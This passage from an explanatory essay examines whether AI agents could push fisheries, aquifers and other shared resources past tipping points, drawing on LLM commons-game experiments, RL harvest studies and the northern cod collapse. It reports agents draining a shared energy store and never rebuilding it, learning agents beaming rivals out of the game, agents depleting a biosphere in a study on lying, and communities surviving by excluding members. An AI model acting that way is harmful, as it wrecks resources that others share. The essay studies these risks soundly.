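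Together the agents needed 11 kWh a night from the store. When the store could regain at least 11 kWh a day, all three models kept it in good shape. When it could regain at most 9.2 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The table shows the results for the second case. Its last two columns show how far, on average, the store was below its most productive level.

| Model | Runs that emptied the store | Average round when it first emptied | Capacity lost by the end | Shortfall, low reasoning effort | Shortfall, high reasoning effort |
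|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 of 10 | 20 | 8% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 9 of 10 | 17 | 12% | 46% | 10% |
| Grok-4.3 | 10 of 10 | 14 | 12% | 58% | 58% |

Small cuts in electricity use could have prevented this. At the start, the agents needed to save a combined 1.8 kWh a night, less than 0.5 kWh each, and each could switch off 3 kWh of demand.

Selfishness alone does not explain why the agents failed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested users would do under the same rules. Such users preserve the store if they value each round at 95% of the one before, but drain it if they value each round at 90%. The agents' results resembled those of users who value each round at about 90–92% of the one before. The agents may have been impatient, may have misunderstood how the store refills, or may have failed to coordinate, and the experiment cannot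 distinguish between these explanations.

After the agents emptied the store, it stayed nearly empty for the rest of the run. An empty store neither refills nor recovers by itself, but the four agents could have restarted it because they had 29 kWh of surplus power each day. If they had put about 5 kWh into the store and then left it alone, it would have been half full again after about five more rounds. They would have had to buy power from the grid in the meantime.

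The collapse therefore lasted mainly because the agents never rebuilt the store, and less because the store had lost capacity. A 12% loss of capacity lowers the most the store can regain in a day from 9.2 to 8.1 kWh, which makes recovery harder but not impossible. Kodiak's red king crab, by contrast, still have not recovered after more than 40 years without commercial fishing.

### Resources that do not grow back

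In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues at DeepMind built an earlier game, later called Commons Harvest, in which agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby. The game treats overuse more harshly, because a patch that the agents have picked clean stays empty until the game resets.

These agents were small neural networks, not language models, and they learned by trial and error over many games. At first they moved almost at random, and the apples lasted. As they became better at collecting apples, they stripped the patches and everyone's harvest fell. Later they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed rivals from the game. Some could then defend a patch and leave enough apples for it to regrow.

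In Commons Harvest, agents learned to sustainably use a resource that does not recover from local collapse. But they learned by causing that collapse repeatedly, and each new game started with full patches. The managers of a cod stock don't get a new stock after each mistake. The agents' solution also depended on keeping others out, which users of an open-access resource cannot do.

Agents may also wrongly believe that a resource will recover. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents built industry and armies that used up a shared biosphere. The researchers told the agents that green energy would restore the biosphere, but it only slowed the loss. The agents used up less of the biosphere when they could see how much was left. Good monitoring may therefore help even when users are wrong about recovery, although the setting is very different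 from a real fishery.

### What these experiments have not compared

The Stockholm researchers gave some groups a threshold and others none, which let them measure its effect. None of these AI experiments makes that comparison. GovSim and SovSim both treat the resource as lost once it falls below a small amount, but neither includes a version without that cutoff. It is therefore unclear whether a threshold makes AI agents more careful, as it did with people, or only makes their mistakes permanent.

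Researchers could test this simply in GovSim by running it once with the usual lake and once with a lake where fish do not regrow below 25 tonnes. They could tell some agents the exact threshold and tell others only that it lies between 10 and 40 tonnes. If AI agents react as people do, those who know the exact threshold should be more careful than agents with the usual lake, and also more careful than those who know only the range. The runs should continue after a collapse so that researchers can see whether the agents stop fishing, and for how long.

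Such a test would need current models, because results from older or smaller ones may not carry over. Several of the 2026 experiments used small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the results so far, more capable models and more reasoning have not always helped. As a king, GPT-5 emptied the pool in every run, while the older GPT-4o never did. More reasoning greatly reduced the drain on the energy store with Gemini but not with GPT or Grok. On Rehm's shrinking lake, more reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but every community that succeeded did so by reducing its membership.

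## Whether AI agents could push real resources past such thresholds

An agent in GovSim catches fish by naming a number, but software in a real fishery or aquifer has to work through boats, pumps and wells, and usually through the people who own them. AI agents could still contribute to a lasting collapse, most plausibly where nobody limits the total take. However, people caused every collapse described so far without AI agents, and similar software could help managers prevent future ones.

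### How much today's systems decide

Tuna fleets leave thousands of rafts drifting at sea because fish gather under floating objects. Many rafts carry a buoy that uses an echo sounder to estimate how much fish is below and sends the estimate to the ship by satellite. The captain still chooses where to sail and whether to set the net.

Automated irrigation systems can act more independently. A controller can start a pump without human approval when a sensor shows that the soil is dry. Vessel-tracking programs only detect fishing, using machine learning to recognise it from the way a ship moves.

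| System | What the software decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Echo-sounder buoys | How much fish is probably under each raft | Where to sail and whether to fish |
| Automated irrigation | When to pump and for how long | The crop, the moisture target and the size of the well |
| AI vessel tracking | Which ships seem to be fishing | Whether to inspect or prosecute |
| Learned catch rules | The catch in a simulation | The quota in a real fishery |
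| LLM agents in commons games | The catch in a simulation | The rules of the game |

The irrigation controller is the closest of these to an autonomous harvester. If it is set to maintain a fixed soil moisture, it pumps most in a drought, when the water level is most likely to reach a new low. A farmer working the same pump by hand would probably pump in much the same way.

### Cheaper search

As the open-access calculation showed, boats keep fishing a smaller stock when their costs fall. How far AI could lower that stock size depends on how much time boats spend searching. If a trawler searches for 60% of the day and hauls fish for the rest, perfect information about where the fish are would let it catch 2.5 times as much. Like the better gear in the earlier example, this would lower its break-even stock from 200,000 tonnes to 80,000, which is below the opening model's threshold. If the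 trawler searches for only a quarter of the day, perfect information would lower its break-even stock only to 150,000 tonnes.

The evidence for this worry comes from people using older technology. *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* fitted a model to past fisheries and found that fleets often kept increasing their effort as the fish ran out. It also describes fishing equipment becoming more powerful and expensive. The idea that AI would continue this trend is an inference, but a reasonable one, because finding fish is largely a prediction problem.

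### Shared mistakes

Agents built on one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 50 boats together aim for a fishing mortality (F) of 0.18, and each boat's catch is typically off by 20%, independently of the others. Most of the errors cancel, so the total is typically off by only about 3%. If all 50 boats rely on one model that is typically off by 20%, the errors don't cancel, and the total is typically off by 20% too.

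In the opening model, the stock collapses if F stays above 0.2025, which is 12.5% above the target. Independent errors would almost never add up to that much, but the shared error would exceed it about a quarter of the time.

This too is an inference. Identical agents in the simulated lake sometimes went after the same fish, but that does not show how often fishing software would fail at the same time. Shared error also predates AI. A quota based on one stock assessment exposes the whole fleet to that assessment's mistakes, as happened with northern cod in the 1980s.

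### Harvesting between surveys

Most fish surveys happen once a year, and a fleet can badly deplete a stock between them. In the opening model, a fishing mortality rate (F) of about 0.73 reduces a stock from 200,000 tonnes to its threshold within a year. North Sea crews fished cod at a higher rate than that in 2001.

AI could shorten the time between a decision and the harvest, but ships would still need days to reach the fish. Pumps respond much faster. A thousand irrigation controllers that react to the same dry forecast could all start pumping on the same night, but they would usually need weeks or months to bring an aquifer to a new low.

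### Catches that hide a decline

Between surveys, a fishing agent would learn about the stock mainly from its own catches, which can mislead it by staying high as the stock shrinks if the remaining fish gather in dense groups. Suppose 500,000 tonnes of cod occupy 10,000 km². A trawl that sweeps a tenth of a square kilometre catches 5 tonnes. If the stock falls to 100,000 tonnes and crowds into 2,000 km², the same trawl still catches 5 tonnes. But 10,000 such trawls would take 10% of the larger stock and 50% of the smaller one.

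Northern cod did something similar. By the spring of 1990, about 450,000 tonnes of cod had packed into 7,000 km², at four times the density of the 1980s (Rose and Kulka, 1999, *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*). The cod stayed that dense through 1992 while their abundance fell fivefold, and catch rates in the area rose. Rose and Kulka conclude that misread catch rates contributed to inflated quotas.

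An AI agent trained to follow high catch rates could make the same mistake as those managers. Better fish-finding could make the mistake worse, since *Time and spatial trends in landing per unit of effort* lists improved detection as one reason catch rates stay steady while a stock declines.

But data from outside the best fishing grounds did show the decline. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of research trawls that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while the share that caught 100–500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. The share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, then dropped to zero. A fleet that fished only the densest spots would have seen almost no change until the end, but an agent that also received the survey results could have seen the decline years earlier.

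### Learning to set catches near a threshold

Researchers have tested several computer methods for choosing a catch, but only in simulations. The clearest warning comes from Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*. They simulated 40 years of data from a stock with an Allee threshold, fitted several models to the data, and calculated the best catches under each model.

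Models with and without a threshold fitted about equally well because the stock had stayed large throughout those years. The Ricker model, which has no threshold, scored better on AIC and BIC, two common measures that penalise complexity. In 100 simulations, using that model to manage the stock consistently drove the stock past its threshold.

Boettiger and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that becomes more uncertain away from the data. It had no data on small stocks, so it treated them as a serious risk. Fishing guided by it never pushed the stock past the threshold, and the catches were worth almost as much as those of a manager who knew the true model.

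The simulated threshold was 63% of the stock's maximum size, far higher than records suggest for most fish. The wrong model did little harm when the threshold was far enough below the stock size managers aimed for. The experiment therefore applies best to the few stocks that might have a high threshold.

Later work used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and learns which ones bring the highest reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained such a program on a simple simulated fishery. The program did about as well as the best possible rule and left slightly more fish in the water.

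They then tested what the program would have advised for Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014. It would have set lower catches than the real ones in every year and eventually closed the fishery. However, the best rule for the training fishery was to stop fishing whenever the stock fell below half its maximum, and that rule would probably have closed the hake fishery too. The result is therefore little evidence for the value of machine learning.

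A second program managed an ecosystem with hysteresis by choosing how much to spend on conservation each year. It spent heavily near the tipping point, and when the ecosystem crossed that point anyway, the program usually rescued it. In three of 100 runs, the ecosystem became so degraded that the program stopped paying to rescue it.

Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, tried harder cases. In the simplest, predators could hold a single fish species at a low level, as in a predator pit, and the program rediscovered the best rule known. In the hardest, boats caught two competing species that shared a predator, and one species' growth rate gradually fell by half. In that case, the program earned more than the standard rules and rarely let any species fall to near-extinction. Fishing at the most profitable fixed rate led to near-extinction in a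 fairly large share of runs.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers penalised near-extinction. The penalty for a crash in year 10 was 10 points, equal to 40 years of the largest steady catch either species could have provided alone at its original growth rate. A company that trained a program on its own profits might leave that penalty out. The simulated manager could also count every fish exactly and control the catch perfectly.

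A more realistic test shows smaller gains. Managers cap the catch of walleye, a freshwater fish, in a fishery that covers about 30 lakes in Alberta. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated this fishery with a typical survey error of 10%. The table shows the average results over 1,000 simulated years.

| Rule | Total catch | Catch of large fish only |
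|---|---|---|
| Simple rule with tuned limits | 253 | 89 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 91 |
| Same share of the stock every year | 237 | 96 |
| Learned rule using stock size | 250 | 93 |
| Learned rule using stock size and average fish weight | 249 | 127 |

The learned rules did no better than a well-tuned simple rule on total catch. They helped only when anglers wanted large fish, in which case knowing the average weight improved the result by about 30%. The simulated walleye had no Allee threshold, so the test does not show how the rules would perform near one.

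A program's objective may matter more than how well it learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a short-sighted open-access agent in a simulated fishery to reproduce the textbook collapse. A fixed catch of half the maximum sustainable yield avoids that collapse without any learning. But because the catch would not shrink with the stock, it would wipe out a stock that fell below about 15% of its maximum size.

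Even when the threshold is known exactly, the optimal plan can still be risky. In To's model, it can be optimal to fish a stock down to its threshold and hold it there, where a small shock is enough to push it below. In Boettiger and colleagues' simulation, the optimal response to a stock already below its threshold was to catch every remaining fish, since the stock would die out anyway. If the threshold were estimated too high, this policy could wipe out a stock that could have recovered.

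### What would hold the agents back

An agent cannot pump more water than its well can deliver or land more fish than its boat can hold. Licences and quotas limit it further. If software halved the cost of finding northern cod, the boats could catch their quota in fewer days, but the legal catch would stay the same. The savings would go to the owners instead of drawing in more boats. Regulators can also restrict the fish-finding technology itself, as regional tuna organisations do by limiting how many active buoys each ship may have.

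Enforcement matters more than whether a person or a program makes the decision. In 2024, Fernando Paolo and colleagues estimated from satellite images that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. Officials can locate fishing vessels with the same kind of machine learning that helps fleets find fish.

Financial incentives may also work better on AI agents than instructions to behave well. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, simulated farmers along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Each farmer decided how many fields to irrigate, and irrigating more left less water for farmers downstream and for fish in the lake at the river's end. Prompting the language models to be altruistic, rational or balanced changed behaviour less than changing the payoffs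 through taxes did in a version of the simulation that experts had refined. If real agents respond similarly, a charge for each cubic metre would save more water than an instruction in the prompt. But the version with taxes used a conventional program to solve the farmers' game, so the study did not purely compare two ways of steering a language model.

Better monitoring could also reveal trouble earlier. *Local overfishing may be avoided by examining parameters of a spatio-temporal model* mapped cod and found that the densest spots looked about the same in 1986 and 1992, even though the stock had collapsed between those years. The paper proposes tracking how concentrated the fish are, because the cod gathered in fewer places as they declined. *The Potential for Spatial Distribution Indices to Signal Thresholds* examines a similar measure, the area that holds high densities of fish. Its results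 suggest that each further loss of that area may go with a larger proportional loss of the stock. Software could update the maps as each boat reports its catch, though neither method needs an AI agent.

The historical record is also somewhat reassuring about AI agents, because people have ignored declines themselves, and an agent that weighed all the data might well do better. In an early study of American whaling, for example, Alexander Starbuck explained falling catches partly by suggesting that the whales had "become shy". Still, several of the collapses followed improvements in gear, so new technology can also make overuse worse.

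Concern is therefore most justified under open access, where lower costs lead directly to a larger harvest. Under an enforced quota, the main danger is that the quota is too high, and AI could either cause or correct that error.

### When it pays to hold back

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) analyses how the prospect of collapse changes each user's incentives. It uses a game in which users' choices affect the chance that a shared environment changes state. It also examines how reinforcement-learning agents would behave in that game.

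In a simplified example, four users share a resource. Each earns $100 a year by limiting their harvest or $120 by overharvesting, but each user who overharvests adds five percentage points to the yearly chance of collapse. After a collapse, nobody earns anything until the resource recovers.

Let g be the value a user places on next year's income relative to this year's. If collapse is permanent and the other three users show restraint, restraint is worth 100/(1 − g) in total and overharvesting is worth 120/(1 − 0.95g). The two are equal at g = 0.8. The table gives the value of g above which restraint is worth more.

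| Yearly chance of recovery after a collapse | Restraint pays if the others show restraint | Restraint pays whatever the others do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 0.80 | Above 0.91 |
| 5% | Above 0.83 | Above 0.95 |
| 10% | Above 0.87 | Never |
| 25% | Never | Never |

In the first row, users with g below 0.80 always gain by overharvesting, which is the usual tragedy of the commons. Between 0.80 and 0.91, users face a coordination problem, because restraint pays only if enough others show it too. Above 0.91, restraint is best for each user whatever the others do, which Barfuss and colleagues call a comedy of the commons. They found that concern for the future can turn the tragedy into a coordination problem, and then into a comedy, if the collapse is severe and distant enough. They also found that even strong concern does not help under some conditions. In the last row, for example, the resource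 recovers too quickly for the threat of collapse to deter anyone.

The designer of a reinforcement-learning program chooses how much future rewards count by setting a discount factor, g. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues explain that the program then favours plans that bring rewards within roughly 1/ln(1/g) steps. If each step is a year, that is about 9 years when g is 0.90 and 99 years when g is 0.99. Northern cod took 24 years to leave the critical zone, so a program with g set to 0.90 would give little weight to such a recovery.

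Patient users can still overuse a resource if they misunderstand it, and the energy-store agents may have misunderstood theirs. A designer also has little reason to make an agent more patient than the owner who pays for it.

### What the answer depends on

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models one responsible group that can restore a resource and several greedy groups that only use it up. The resource collapses if the greedy groups together extract more than the responsible group can restore. It can survive many greedy groups if their leaders limit their groups' extraction, since a leader who triggers a collapse ends up with nothing. But the model assumes that the leaders can see the total extraction, and in some outcomes they all take so much that no single leader could prevent the collapse.

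Researchers could test how much a limit on the total catch matters by comparing catches before and after fleets adopt fish-finding software. If catches rise in fisheries without an enforced quota but stay level in those with one, that suggests the quota is preventing the increase. The comparison would have to include unreported catches, because cheaper fishing also makes it more profitable to exceed the quota illegally.

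An agent that doesn't know where a threshold is cannot safely find it by trial and error. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) formalizes this for a harvester who knows only how likely each possible threshold is. While reserves stay above their previous lowest level, the harvester faces no immediate risk of crossing the threshold but learns nothing more about where it is. The harvester can learn more only by reducing reserves to a new low, which may cause the collapse.

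Researchers could use past collapses to test whether better forecasting can help. They could give a program only the data on northern cod that existed in 1989, and do the same for stocks that later stayed healthy. A useful method would warn of the cod collapse without raising many false alarms about the healthy stocks. The program could not have been trained on information about what happened to these stocks later, which rules out most language models.

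*Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann et al., 2018) studies a game in which a group can suffer repeated losses unless its members contribute to prevent them. Waiting to see what happens works only if players know when they have to contribute and their contributions can remove the risk. Managers who rely on yearly surveys often get feedback too slowly to know when they have to act.

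Feedback in a fishery is too slow if boats could catch more fish before the next reliable estimate than the stock can lose before reaching its suspected threshold. This is true whoever is fishing. A trial could test whether faster information leads to smaller catches when a stock declines by giving some fleets weekly stock estimates and others yearly ones.

Switching off an AI agent is easier than stopping a decline it has started. Northern cod kept declining for three years after the fishery closed, and thick clay in an aquifer can keep compacting for decades after pumping stops. The agent therefore has to be told to stop well before the resource reaches the threshold, with a larger margin for resources that respond slowly.

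Regulators could test how quickly harvesting would stop by running an unannounced drill. They would order a group of automated pumps or boats to stop, then measure how long the harvest took to reach zero and how many operators switched to manual control. Testing how the fishery or aquifer responds would take years of monitoring after a real cut, as was done with boreholes near Houston.
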